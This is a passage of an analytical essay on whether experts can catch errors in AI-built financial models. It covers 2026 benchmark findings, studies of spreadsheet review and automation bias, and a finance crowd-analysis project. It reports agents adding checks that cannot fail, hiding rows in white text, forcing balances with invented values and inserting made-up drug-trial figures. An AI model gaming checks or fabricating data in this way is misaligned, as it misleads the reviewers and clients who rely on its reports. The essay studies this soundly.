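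Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework notes that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. But a bank can't monitor an event that has not happened yet. It can only imagine one and calculate how much the model's positions would lose, a procedure called stress testing. The result depends on which events the bank imagines, and an agent that overlooked a danger when it built the strategy may overlook it again when it designs the test.

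Some limits avoid this problem because they don't rely on an estimate of risk. If a bank buys shares for 10 million without borrowing, it cannot lose more than 10 million on them, however badly the model behind the purchase fails. If it sells insurance, it can cap the payout in the contract. Supporters of judging models by results therefore have a good answer wherever a contract fixes the largest possible loss.

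If no contract limits the loss, somebody has to work out beforehand how large it could be. In the example, a person can find the figure of 300 in an afternoon by reading the terms of the insurance and working out what the bank would owe after a crash. A loss of that size would most likely not appear in the strategy's results for decades.

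## What AI-built financial models get wrong and how visible the faults are

Reading a workbook is a good way to check it only if a reader can see its faults. In 2026, several research groups had AI agents build financial models and graded the results in enough detail to show what goes wrong. The groups used different tasks, language models and grading methods, so their scores are not comparable, but they found similar kinds of error.

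### Workbooks built from scratch

In October, Poeltl and colleagues published MBABench-2.0, a set of 101 tasks that range from company valuations to personal-finance calculators. Each agent received instructions, assumptions, data, layout rules and a list of questions, and had to build the workbook. The researchers tested about 20 agents, each of which paired one of eight language models with software such as an Excel add-in or a coding tool.

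To pass, a workbook had to answer every question correctly and break very few of more than 100 rules on matters such as labels, units and formula clarity. An AI judge applied most of the rules. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra running in the company's coding tool, passed 16% of the tasks.

Many workbooks with correct numbers still failed, for example because nobody could reuse them with different dates. The top agent got every answer right on 59% of the tasks of medium difficulty or above, and on 45% of the hardest. These accuracy figures are the more relevant ones for an expert who has to approve a valuation.

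The researchers examined every attempt with a wrong answer and sorted the attempts by cause. The last column of the table gives the kind of fault that fits best.

| Cause | Share of failed attempts | Example | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading the instructions | 44% | Paying a full month's salary twice a month | Mostly methodological |
| Lack of professional judgement | 28% | Comparing two profit figures that cover different income | Mostly methodological |
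| Delivery and technical failures | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank | Mechanical |
| Implementation errors | 11% | Recording a tax payment as money coming in | Mechanical |
| Missing sense checks | 2% | Letting the share of customers who use a product pass 100% | Assumption |

Anyone who opens the workbook will notice blank answer cells, and a careful reader can find a tax payment with the wrong sign. The error in the profit comparison is much harder to spot. Suppose a company earned a gross profit of 400 and other income of 30, and had budgeted a gross profit of 410. An agent that includes the other income reports 430 and concludes that the company beat its budget by 20, when it actually fell short by 10. The subtraction is correct and both rows are labeled "gross profit", so a reader has to know what each figure includes to catch the error.

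The researchers conclude that stronger agents make far fewer errors in building the workbook, but no fewer misreadings or errors of judgement. Among the 12 agents that used Claude or GPT models, misreading and poor judgement caused 85% of the failed attempts, and errors in building or delivering the workbook caused 13%. Among the eight that used other language models, the figures were 52% and 47%.

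The second half of that conclusion is less certain than the first. Each failed attempt counts under only one cause, so when an agent leaves the answers blank, there is no way to tell whether it also misread the question. The figures may therefore understate how often weaker agents misread questions.

### A forecast for 3,653 days

The DayMonthYear task shows how a wrong valuation can look reasonable. The agent has to forecast a company's three financial statements for every day of ten years, value the company from its monthly cash flows and answer 130 questions. Poeltl and colleagues describe a mistake that a modeller could easily make at each step.

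One error is to value the company 201 days too early, which makes the result about 4% too low. No cell displays the date that Excel's present-value function assumes, so a reader has to know how the function works and compare the assumed date with the one requested. A sensitivity test doesn't reveal the error, because the value still falls when the discount rate rises, as it should. Comparing the company with similar ones doesn't reveal it either, because such estimates are seldom accurate to within 4%.

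Another error involves a cost that averages 100 a day over a seven-day week but arises only from Monday to Friday. The weekly total should be 700, so the model should enter 140 for each weekday. If it enters 100, the total is only 500. The faulty version may look more convincing because 100 matches the figure in the instructions, while 140 needs an explanation.

The discount rate creates a subtler problem. It is the average return that shareholders and lenders require, weighted by how much of the company each group finances. The weights depend on what the shares are worth, which depends on the discount rate. A modeller therefore guesses the value of the shares, calculates a new value and repeats the process until the two agree. In the researchers' example, someone guesses 60 million, gets 80 million and stops, leaving a discount rate that is still based on 60 million.

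Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose the company owes 40 million at 5% interest, its shareholders require 11%, and its cash flow will be 7.92 million next year and grow by 2% a year. With the shares at 60 million, the discount rate is 0.6 × 11% + 0.4 × 5% = 8.6%, so

value of the shares = 7.92 / (0.086 − 0.02) − 40 = 80 million

But if the shares are worth 80 million, shareholders finance two-thirds of the company and the discount rate is 9%, which lowers the value of the shares to about 73 million. Further rounds of the calculation converge on 74.7 million. Stopping after one round makes the valuation 7% too high, even though each formula is correct.

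Of the agents the researchers tested, only Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Cowork application answered all 130 questions correctly. On one question, seven agents gave the company's total share capital, 933.6 million, instead of the cash-flow movement, 26.4 million. The larger figure belongs on the balance sheet, so a reviewer would have to reread the question to notice the mistake. Another agent's cash balance was off by about 47 million, and one agent replaced the daily model with 120 monthly periods.

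Even the only fully accurate workbook, with 130 correct answers, failed the test. The agent had hardcoded the dates and the ten-year horizon, and the model broke when key inputs changed substantially. A reviewer who tried extreme inputs could have rejected this workbook and approved one that was wrong but more robust.

### Checks that always pass

Agents often add their own checks to a workbook, and a busy reviewer may rely on them. Poeltl and colleagues found that many of these checks confirm very little. In one workbook, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest values from those years. This check can't fail, because an average always lies within the range of the values used to calculate it. If growth had been 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 10%, the forecast of 4% would pass whether or not it was sensible.

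Workbooks also tend to have a single cell that summarises all the checks. In one by the language model Grok 4.6, this cell counted how many of 24 checks showed "FAIL" and displayed "OK" if there were none. A broken check shows an Excel error message instead of "FAIL", so the summary cell did not count it. The researchers found the same problem in dozens of workbooks by several agents.

*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, April 2026) described worse cases. Agents often forced a balance sheet to balance by inserting implausible invented values. Instead of using Excel's standard tool for showing how a result varies with its inputs, one agent imitated it with about 88 hidden rows that had missing labels and white text.

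A reviewer should not treat the agents' built-in checks as independent evidence, though none of this proves that the agents were trying to deceive anyone. A quick precaution is to change one balance, see whether the summary cell shows a failure, and then restore the original.

### Correct formulas with the wrong inputs

The *Excel Modeling Benchmark* from Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, measures how often a sound formula produces a wrong number. Each task would take a human expert at least five hours. When an agent builds a workbook from scratch, graders check separately whether the formulas draw on the right cells and whether the values are right. In the results of 20 October 2026, the overall leader, Claude Fable 5.1, passed 89% of the formula checks but only 64% of the value checks.

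Vals AI explains that a formula passes if it points to the right input cells. If one of those cells contains a wrong figure, the formula still calculates a wrong value. The same gap appears in much weaker language models:

| Language model | Formula checks passed | Number checks passed | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47% | 20% | 27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 78% | 51% | 27 |
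| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 89% | 64% | 25 |

Agents have improved a great deal on both formula and number checks, but wrong numbers now make up a larger share of the remaining faults. Gemini 3 Flash failed 53% of the formula checks and 80% of the number checks, so wrong numbers were about one and a half times as common as wrong formulas. Claude Fable 5.1 failed 11% and 36%, which made wrong numbers more than three times as common. Someone who reads only the formulas in a better agent's workbook will therefore probably find a smaller share of its faults.

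Scores were lowest on company valuations and leveraged buyouts, which are purchases financed largely with debt. Vals AI attributes this to the long chains of linked calculations in these tasks, where one error affects everything after it. Vals AI has since replaced this version of the test with one that uses a newer AI grader.

*DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, November 2026) examines where wrong inputs come from by giving agents the kind of material that analysts receive on a real deal. Its 21 tasks take a professional an average of 27 hours each. Each task comes with about 19 files, including emails and meeting notes that may contradict one another. Finance professionals wrote an average of 84 criteria per task, covering both the agent's working and its answer. Of 22 configurations, GPT-6 Astra met the most criteria (57.6%), but the top four were too close to rank.

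In a lending task, agents did the arithmetic correctly when calculating how much a company could borrow, but they started from the wrong earnings subtotal. For example, if a lender allows debt of four times earnings and the agent uses a subtotal of 25 instead of the correct 20, it will report a limit of 100 instead of 80. In a task about royalties on a drug, agents applied the payment rules correctly to a forecast that left out an entire sales channel.

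Agents also found important evidence and then did not use it. In one acquisition, a different closing date would have lowered the required offer by $1.25 million. The leading language models missed this saving in every attempt, though several attempts mentioned the clause that let the buyer choose the date. A reviewer who saw the clause in an agent's notes might reasonably assume the agent had taken it into account.

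Hahn and colleagues caution that failed criteria are not separate mistakes, because one wrong earnings figure can also make the debt limit, fees, valuation and investors' return wrong. A single correction may therefore repair much of a workbook. Until then, however, the affected figures will agree with one another, so comparing them will not reveal the problem.

*FinDeepIndicator* (2026) found the same weakness in a simpler task, calculating individual financial indicators. The researchers sampled 300 failures and looked for the first error in each. In 87.7% of them, that error was in the data, most often a figure taken from the wrong place. Only 8.6% began with a wrong formula and 2.6% with a calculation error.

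Newer language models still have trouble with this kind of work. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on Vals AI's *Finance Agent* on 19 November with a score of 69%. The test covers the research that analysts do rather than model building.

### What bankers see with and without a list

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker et al., April 2026) is the closest study so far of how experts grade such work. The researchers consulted 502 current and former investment bankers and produced 100 tasks, which took bankers five hours on average and up to 21. Of the nine language models they tested, GPT-5.4 did best, but only 2% of its outputs met every criterion the bankers considered critical.

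The researchers also asked 21 bankers for an overall opinion of work by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In 172 ratings, the bankers never judged an output ready to send to their boss without changes.

Some of the faults were hard to see. Claude Opus 4.6 produced workbooks that looked promising, but typed in most of the key values instead of calculating them. In a merger model, GPT-5.4 added $75 million of cost savings to revenue instead of subtracting them from costs. If revenue were $1,000 million and costs were $800 million, profit would be $275 million either way. A reviewer who checked only profit would miss the error, but revenue would be 7.5% too high, and so would any valuation based on a multiple of revenue.

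GPT-5.4 also invented data. Its comparison of medicines required trial results for a drug called eblasakimab. It noted the need for a source to avoid relying on memory, found no company filings, and put precise trial figures into the slides anyway. The researchers point out that a banker in a hurry might not check such a figure for a little-known drug.

Each task has a list of pass-or-fail criteria, about 150 on average, to keep grading consistent. One criterion, for example, requires first-year earnings per share of about $2.70, to within five cents. Two experienced bankers independently graded outputs from 13 tasks on a total of 1,356 criteria and agreed on 84.6% of them.

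Two people who passed and failed criteria at random, at the same rates as these bankers, would have agreed about half the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, shows how far real agreement goes beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.846 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.69

That is fairly good, but it still leaves the two bankers at odds on about 23 criteria in a list of 150.

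The two bankers agreed with each other 84.6% of the time, and a third settled their disagreements. An AI verifier matched the settled verdicts on 88.2% of the criteria. That doesn't make it a better grader than a banker, because the 84.6% measures agreement between the bankers, not agreement with the settled verdicts. The two bankers matched those verdicts on 90.9% and 85.8% of the criteria, though they had an advantage because their own answers had helped decide them. The verifier is about as reliable as a banker at applying a list of criteria, but it tends to be lenient and passed 18.6% of the criteria that the output had failed.

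Experts can grade AI-generated work fairly consistently when they have a list of what to look for, but they do much less well without one. Before the lists existed, Lau and colleagues asked groups of bankers to criticise the same outputs freely, and different bankers pointed out different flaws. When one banker gave an output one of the better ratings for being ready to send, a second banker agreed well under half the time. In another exercise, bankers chose the better of two outputs, and many later admitted that they had forgotten critical checks, such as whether the key values were formulas.

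A reviewer in an ordinary office has no such list, because making one takes more work than building the model. Each list's author first completed the task by hand, and at least three other bankers then reviewed the result. In total, 172 bankers spent more than 5,700 hours creating the tasks. To write down that earnings per share should be $2.70, a reviewer must first calculate it, which means rebuilding part of the model.

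Part of a list can be reused, however. The rule that cost savings reduce costs rather than add to revenue applies to every merger, and the bankers had templates for common types of task, where they filled in only the key values. A firm could collect such rules from its past mistakes. Its reviewers could use them to catch methodological faults, but not to find the right figure for the next company's earnings.

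### How human experts compare

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how well people would do. Krumdick and colleagues had human experts and two AI agents build the same ten models, then had experts grade all of them against detailed criteria. Even with these criteria, grading took more than two and a half hours per task.

| Builder | Average score | Average time | Workbooks easier to rebuild than to correct |
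|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 77.2% | 18.3 hours | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.9% | 1.0 hours | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.8% | 0.7 hours | 6 of 10 |

GPT-5.4 outscored the human expert on three of the ten tasks, so the gap was already modest in April, and newer agents may well have closed it. The study is small, and an average score may not show whether a workbook needs minor repairs or is useless.

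The human workbooks were mechanically sound, with correctly linked formulas that a reviewer could follow, but their forecasts were weak. Some experts held costs at a fixed percentage of sales, averaged a few recent years despite a clear trend, or assumed constant growth without giving a reason. If costs have risen from 60% to 62% to 64% of sales, the average is 62%, but continuing the trend gives 66%. On sales of 1,000, using the average produces a forecast profit of 380 instead of 340.

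An expert who approves a colleague's model also has to question its assumptions, much as Green, Hand and Zhang found with brokers' valuations. With an AI-generated model, a reviewer can no longer reasonably expect that someone has read the source documents properly or that the numbers in the input cells are real.

Krumdick and colleagues also tried an AI judge, which consistently gave AI-generated workbooks higher marks than human experts did. Detailed criteria, which also help bankers grade, raised the correlation between its scores and the experts' from 0.20 to 0.62.

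### Which faults are becoming rarer

Mechanical faults are becoming rarer. In the April tests by Lau and colleagues, faulty code and formulas were the most common type of failure for all nine language models. By October, leading agents passed nearly 90% of Vals AI's formula checks, and construction errors caused only a small part of the strongest agents' failures in MBABench-2.0. The tests differ too much to measure a trend between them, but within each October test, better language models also made fewer such errors.

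AI-built financial models still contain methodological faults, mainly misread instructions and departures from standard practice. A reader can find many of them, but usually needs the original request as well as the workbook. For example, the figure of 933.6 million that seven agents reported looks wrong only when compared with the question.

Faulty assumptions also remain. Some, such as a wrong earnings subtotal or an invented trial result, look like any other input, but a reviewer can show that they are wrong by checking the source documents. The main obstacle is the number of inputs. Tracing 300 inputs at two minutes each would take ten hours.

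The tests reveal least about assumptions that can't be checked against a document, such as the perpetual growth rate. Poeltl and colleagues supplied the assumptions, so their agents had few chances to choose bad ones. In tests where agents choose their own, graders compare them with what an expert considered reasonable. An agent that assumes 3% growth may lose marks if the expert preferred 2%, but that shows only that the two disagree.

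## Whether reviewers catch the errors in front of them

Many faults in AI-built models are visible to someone who looks in the right place, but reviewers may not look there or may not recognise what they see. To measure how often people catch errors, researchers can give them work with known errors and count the ones they report. Researchers used this method on spreadsheets decades before AI agents could build them.

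### What people miss in human spreadsheets

In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) asked 60 undergraduates to inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors and tried to stop them from rushing. The spreadsheet had only about 20 different formulas, and *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on controlling spreadsheets in companies, reports that the students needed about 45 minutes to inspect it. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors and were overconfident. They then met in groups of three, which found 83%.

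The groups found only errors that a member had already noticed, and one group dropped one of these. If each student independently had a 63% chance of finding any given error, at least one of a group's three members would find it 95% of the time (1 − 0.37³). The groups fell well short of that because their members tended to miss the same errors.

Software reviewers show the same pattern. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) cites a study in which individuals found 23% of planted errors and teams of three found 44%. Three people each finding 23% independently would together find about 54%. Having a second person review a valuation is worthwhile, but it offers less protection than it seems to.

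Professionals do somewhat better than students, though not always. In *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance*, Galletta, Abraham and colleagues (1993) gave 30 certified public accountants and 30 MBA students six small spreadsheets, each with up to two simple, conspicuous errors. The accountants were better at finding accounting errors, but spreadsheet experts were no better than novices at finding faulty formulas. In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) compared 13 professionals, most of them accountants or financial analysts, with 34 accounting and finance students. The professionals corrected more errors and took an average of 28 minutes, compared with 36 for the students.

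Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, because people who plant errors tend to choose simple ones. Aurigemma and Panko therefore used income forecasts that students had built from a written description. The forecasts contained 97 real errors. Other students then inspected one forecast each, without knowing whether it contained any errors.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Errors | Share found or corrected |
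|---|---|---|---|
| Galletta and colleagues | Accountants and MBA students | Planted | 55% |
| Panko | Students alone | Planted | 63% |
| Panko | Students in groups of three | Planted | 83% |
| Bishop and McDaid | Students | Planted | 58% |
| Bishop and McDaid | Professionals | Planted | 72% |
| Aurigemma and Panko | Students | Genuine | 56% |

Reviewers catch some types of error much more often than others. Aurigemma and Panko's students found 69% of the slips builders made while typing a formula, but only 48% of the mistakes in the plan behind it, such as choosing the wrong calculation. Planning mistakes made up 84% of the errors. They resemble the misread instructions and lapses of judgement that now cause most of the strongest agents' failures.

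Bishop and McDaid also recorded which cells each person selected and for how long. People who looked at more cells corrected more errors, but they sometimes missed errors in cells they had looked at. One formula was meant to show a warning when expenses exceeded 70,000, but somebody had typed 7,000. Although the sheet stated the correct limit, only 38% of the professionals fixed the formula. Nearly all the professionals had visited the cell exactly twice, and even those who fixed it spent only about 14 seconds on the first visit. The researchers suggest that the professionals grasped the logic easily and so overlooked the number. AI-generated workbooks also commonly contain sound formulas with wrong numbers.

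Another formula referred to the wrong cell and also multiplied by four to turn a quarterly cost into a yearly one, although the correct cell already held a yearly cost. Again, 38% of the professionals corrected it. A further 46% noticed that something was wrong but repaired it incorrectly. Most of these fixed the reference but left the multiplication in place, apparently because finding one fault made them think they had finished.

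Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues (1996), in *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, asked 113 MBA students to search for eight errors. Students who could see the formulas did no better than those who saw only the final numbers. Students who worked from a printout found more errors than those who worked on a screen, though they took longer. Experienced modellers presumably get more out of formulas than students do, but the result suggests that even experts may not be able to judge a model reliably by reading it.

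### Checking figures that an AI system extracted

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment on comparing a number with its source, a task that reviewers of AI-generated models often face. In it, 2,784 crowdworkers saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure for a particular year and category, supposedly extracted by an AI system, and participants had to accept or reject it. The researchers had written the figures themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on the same task.

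Participants caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and 77% of those copied from the wrong cell. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to apply a rule about which emissions count, even though the rules were on the screen. One table had a correct figure, but understanding why it was correct required knowing two ways of measuring emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants judged that figure correctly.

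The researchers scored each person on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure. They required half the participants to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. These participants missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for the others). An employer who makes reviewers document every objection might likewise receive fewer objections, both valid and mistaken.

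A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small, or participants may already have been trying as hard as they could. Whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong also made no difference, which suggests that a few early mistakes do not make reviewers more wary.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had completed a survey about AI and automation. Those with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures.

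The advantage of scepticism depends partly on how many figures are wrong. A participant who rejected everything would have scored 4 out of 7, or 57%, not far below the actual average. Suppose a sceptic rejects 75% of wrong figures and 30% of right ones, while a more trusting reviewer rejects 60% and 15%. On the seven tables, the sceptic would be right 73% of the time and the trusting reviewer 71%. If only 5% of figures were wrong, the sceptic would be right 70% of the time and the trusting reviewer 84%. The sceptic would still catch more errors, but would also raise twice as many false alarms for someone to investigate.

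The experiment had no group that extracted the figures without suggestions, so it cannot show whether the AI label made people less careful.

### Judging an analysis from its description

Checking a whole analysis is harder than checking one figure. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed ten marketing and sales professionals a language model's answers to eight business questions, based on sales data for an imaginary television company. Participants read a plain-language account of the method and results but did not see the code. The researchers warned them on every task that the AI often made mistakes, had them restate its method in their own words, and offered a $6 bonus to the three who did best.

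The participants did not catch any of the flaws consistently, and all ten missed some serious ones. They were better at criticising what the AI had done than at noticing what it had left out. When the AI looked for ways to raise sales, it never considered spending more on advertising than the company had spent before, and nobody objected. When it explained sudden peaks in sales, it ignored holidays, and most participants overlooked this, although anyone in marketing knows that holidays affect sales.

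In a second survey, 18 other professionals read answers laid out in separate steps. This layout helped people notice an obvious flaw, that the AI tried only a price of $1,000 when it had to estimate sales for prices between $800 and $1,200. Eight of nine people noticed it, compared with five of ten in the first survey. Of the nine who were also shown two alternative methods for each step, only four noticed it. The alternatives seemed to help on some other questions, but the groups were too small to show whether they are useful.

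These participants had no professional experience in programming or data science, so they resemble a manager who approves an analysis more than an expert who could have done it. Warnings can still help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting in which warnings reduced the influence of biased AI advice. A warning may make people less willing to follow bad advice, but it may not help them see what the advice leaves out.

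### Whether people defer to AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (PNAS Nexus), tested whether people treat AI work differently by showing them identical work and changing only its stated source. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student's exercise, a list showing which of the five answers were right, and a grade of 5 out of 10 attributed to either a colleague or an AI system. The grade was either harsh, because the student had four answers right and deserved 8, or lenient, because the student had one right and deserved 2.

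Teachers then gave their own grade. In the harsh version, their grades differed from the fair grade by an average of 1.4 points when the 5 came from a colleague and 1.6 points when it came from an AI system. After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, subjects and regions, the researchers put the difference at 0.3 points, or 22%. In the lenient version, the averages were 1.9 points when the suggested grade came from a colleague and 1.8 when it came from the AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

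Teachers could find the fair grade just by counting, yet the grades they gave were well away from it even when they thought a colleague had made the mistake. The AI label therefore mattered less than this general failure to correct the grade, though it made the failure worse. Deference to the harsh AI grade was clearest among teachers who were younger, held postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups were uncertain. Each teacher graded one exercise in a survey, and no real student was affected. If the pattern extends to finance, reviewers might question a low AI valuation less than an equally mistaken high one, because the low one looks rigorous.

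Better AI can also make people try less. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each, with AI recommendations of differing quality. The recruiters judged applicants' mathematical ability, and Dell'Acqua could compare their choices with real scores because the data came from an international test of adult skills (Collins, 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*). According to a Harvard summary, recruiters with the weaker AI were less likely to choose its recommended candidate automatically. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work, reports that recruiters with the stronger AI made worse decisions than those with weaker AI or none.

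A more accurate agent can leave a bank with fewer bad models even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors, so a lower catch rate is not a reason to choose a weaker agent. If a strong agent gets 5% of models wrong and reviewers catch a fifth of those, 4% of its models are still wrong after review. An agent that gets 15% wrong would leave fewer errors only if reviewers caught more than about 73% of them.

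Mollick also describes an experiment closer to financial work, in which management consultants worked on a business problem with misleading data and a tricky statistical issue. Among those working without AI, 84% reached the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those using it.

People can follow an AI's preferences even when they would not have had those preferences on their own. Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates with help from simulated AI systems that favoured certain races. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that participants showed little bias without recommendations, but followed severely biased recommendations about 90% of the time.

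### When people discount AI

Auditors have shown the opposite tendency. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) gave auditors evidence that contradicted a client's estimate. The auditors proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from their own firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist, especially if the client had used relatively objective inputs. For example, if a client values a business at 2,000 and the audit firm estimates 1,667, an auditor might ask for a reduction of 300 when a colleague made the firm's estimate, but only 200 when an AI system did. If the AI is right, the smaller reduction leaves more of the client's overstatement uncorrected.

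A fuller explanation can remove the difference in how much auditors rely on AI and human specialists. In *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022), 98 audit managers learned from either a human specialist or an AI system that an insurance reserve was $28 million too low. When the memo only briefly outlined the method, managers relied less on the AI. When it described the method and assumptions in detail, they relied more on the AI and less on the human specialist, and treated the two about equally. The fall in reliance on the specialist suggests that managers had been trusting human specialists without checking their work.

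According to the Gies College of Business (2025), Jenny Ulla and Benjamin Commerford found that reliance on an AI's estimates also depends on how the firm describes the system's ability to adapt.

Financial executives did not share the auditors' reluctance. *Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (Wisconsin School of Business, 2026) describes an experiment in which Emily Griffith, Cassandra Estep and Nikki MacKenzie asked 115 executives, mostly chief executives, finance chiefs and controllers, to value a fictitious company's patent after seeing an auditor's estimate. The researchers varied whether the company used AI in its own reporting and whether the auditor's estimate came from AI. When the company did not use AI, executives found the two kinds of estimate about equally reasonable. When it did, they moved nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure if that figure came from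 AI, a difference of just over $1 million in the patent's value.

These experiments measured how far people relied on a source, not how many errors they caught. Discounting an AI estimate is a mistake only if the estimate deserved more weight, and that can't be checked for a patent because its true value is unknown. But when people respond differently to identical evidence because of its label, the label has influenced their judgement more than it should have.

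The results may conflict because people tend to leave an existing figure alone. The auditors who discounted AI kept more of the client's estimate, and the teachers who deferred to it kept more of the original grade. The executives do not fit this pattern, since those at AI-using companies moved further from the starting figure when AI challenged it. Familiarity with AI may explain their behavior better. In either case, a firm cannot assume that its reviewers will trust an AI-generated valuation too much and an AI checker's objections too little, or the reverse, so it would have to measure both.

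### How far this applies to senior experts

A senior expert reviewing a complete valuation should have some advantages over most of these participants. The expert knows the subject, can consult the company's accounts, and has a reputation to protect. The accountants in Galletta and colleagues' first study and the professionals in Bishop and McDaid's study benefited from their experience.

However, professional knowledge may help less against AI errors. DHInsights describes experiments in which doctors judged a treatment after an AI had sorted patients by their predicted response to it. When the treatment did not work, the doctors failed to notice, much as lay people had in an earlier study.

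Real models are also harder to review because they are larger. Panko's students took about 45 minutes to check 20 formulas. At that pace, a workbook with 300 different formulas would take more than 11 hours, and an expert with four hours would reach about 107 of them. If errors were spread evenly and the expert found 72% of those in the formulas reached, they would find about 26% of all the errors. This is only a rough estimate, because experts may work faster and can start with the formulas that matter most, but a detection rate from a small spreadsheet is probably too optimistic for a large one.

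Participants in most of the experiments also knew, or had good reason to suspect, that there were errors to find. A reviewer whose last thirty workbooks were sound has less reason to look for errors, and research on complacency and rare targets suggests that this lowers detection rates further.

### The missing trial

None of these experiments tested senior finance experts on a complete AI-generated model with known errors, and no published trial seems to have done so. Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers would behave like their crowdworkers, and Goulas and colleagues suggest using their design in finance. The 2026 tests, in which bankers and modellers graded AI-generated workbooks, came closer but did not measure what share of known errors an ordinary review would catch.

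A suitable trial would recruit people who already sign off valuations. Each would receive a company's accounts, the original request and a workbook that an agent had built from them. Other experts would first rebuild each model and agree on a list of its faults. The trial would use the agent's own mistakes because planted errors tend to be simple. Some workbooks should be sound, so that reviewers could not score well by rejecting everything.

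The researchers would tell reviewers, at random, that either an AI agent or a junior colleague had built the workbook, and would randomly give them either four or twelve hours to review it. They would record whether each reviewer approved the workbook, which faults the reviewer found, how many false alarms they raised, and how wrong the valuation was afterwards. A log of cell activity like Bishop and McDaid's would show which missed faults reviewers had never looked at and which they had seen and accepted. More time might help reviewers catch the first kind but would probably do little for the second.

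The number of experts needed depends on the size of the difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose reviewers catch a serious fault 40% of the time in four hours and 60% of the time in twelve. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94 reviews

With 100 reviews of faulty workbooks in each group, the experts would spend 400 + 1,200 = 1,600 hours. Adding an equal number of sound workbooks would bring the total to 3,200 hours. That is a lot of expert time, but bankers spent longer creating the tasks for BankerToolBench.

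The trial would still not show how experts perform when faults are rare. If one workbook in 20 were faulty, getting the same 200 reviews of faulty workbooks would take 4,000 reviews, or about 32,000 hours. It would be more practical for firms to slip workbooks with known faults into ordinary work, as the mammogram researchers did with their cancer cases, and make sure that nobody used any that were approved by mistake.

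Even this trial could score reviewers only on faults that the experts who prepared it agreed were faults. They would agree about an omitted pension debt, but might not about a perpetual growth rate of 3%.

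## Whether economists have a correct answer to check against

Economists with the same data and question often reach different answers, and there may be no way to show which is right. A reviewer of an AI-generated economic study may therefore have no known correct answer to check it against. A large experiment in finance measured how much competent researchers' answers can differ.

### 164 teams and 720 million trades

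*Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) describes the Finance Crowd Analysis Project, or #fincap. The exchange operator Deutsche Börse supplied records of 720 million trades between 2002 and 2018 in futures on an index of large euro-area companies. The organisers gave the records to 164 research teams and asked each to test the same six hypotheses. Each hypothesis was that a particular feature of the market had not changed over time, and every team had to estimate that feature's average yearly change in per cent.

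One of the simpler hypotheses concerned clients' share of trading volume. Each record already showed whether an exchange member had made the trade for a client or for itself. The median estimate was a fall of 3.3% a year, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from a fall of 2.4% to a fall of 3.5%.

A market is efficient in this sense if past price movements don't help predict later ones. Efficiency was harder to measure because no column in the data records it, so each team had to choose its own method. The median estimate was that efficiency fell by 1.1% a year. The middle half of the estimates ranged from −6.2% to +0.5%, so at least a quarter of the teams found that efficiency had improved. The most extreme estimates were −171% and +74,491%.

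The organisers call the width of the middle half of the teams' estimates the nonstandard error. Someone who reads a single paper sees only the ordinary standard error, which reflects just the limited sample. For market efficiency, the median team's standard error was 2.5 percentage points. If each team had drawn its own sample, uncertainty of that size would have spread the middle half over about 1.35 × 2.5 = 3.4 points. The nonstandard error was 6.7 points, even though all the teams had the same sample.

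Inexperience doesn't explain much of this disagreement. About half the teams included an associate or full professor, and stronger teams disagreed about as much as weaker ones, although they produced fewer extreme estimates. But papers that outside reviewers rated more highly had more similar estimates. The teams received written feedback, saw the five best-rated papers and had several chances to revise, which together cut the nonstandard error by 47%.

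Most teams did not expect so much disagreement. The organisers offered money for accurate predictions of the spread, but the average prediction was 72% too low. An expert reviewer may also underestimate how many other reasonable analyses there are, and so trust one too much.

### AI agents on the same task

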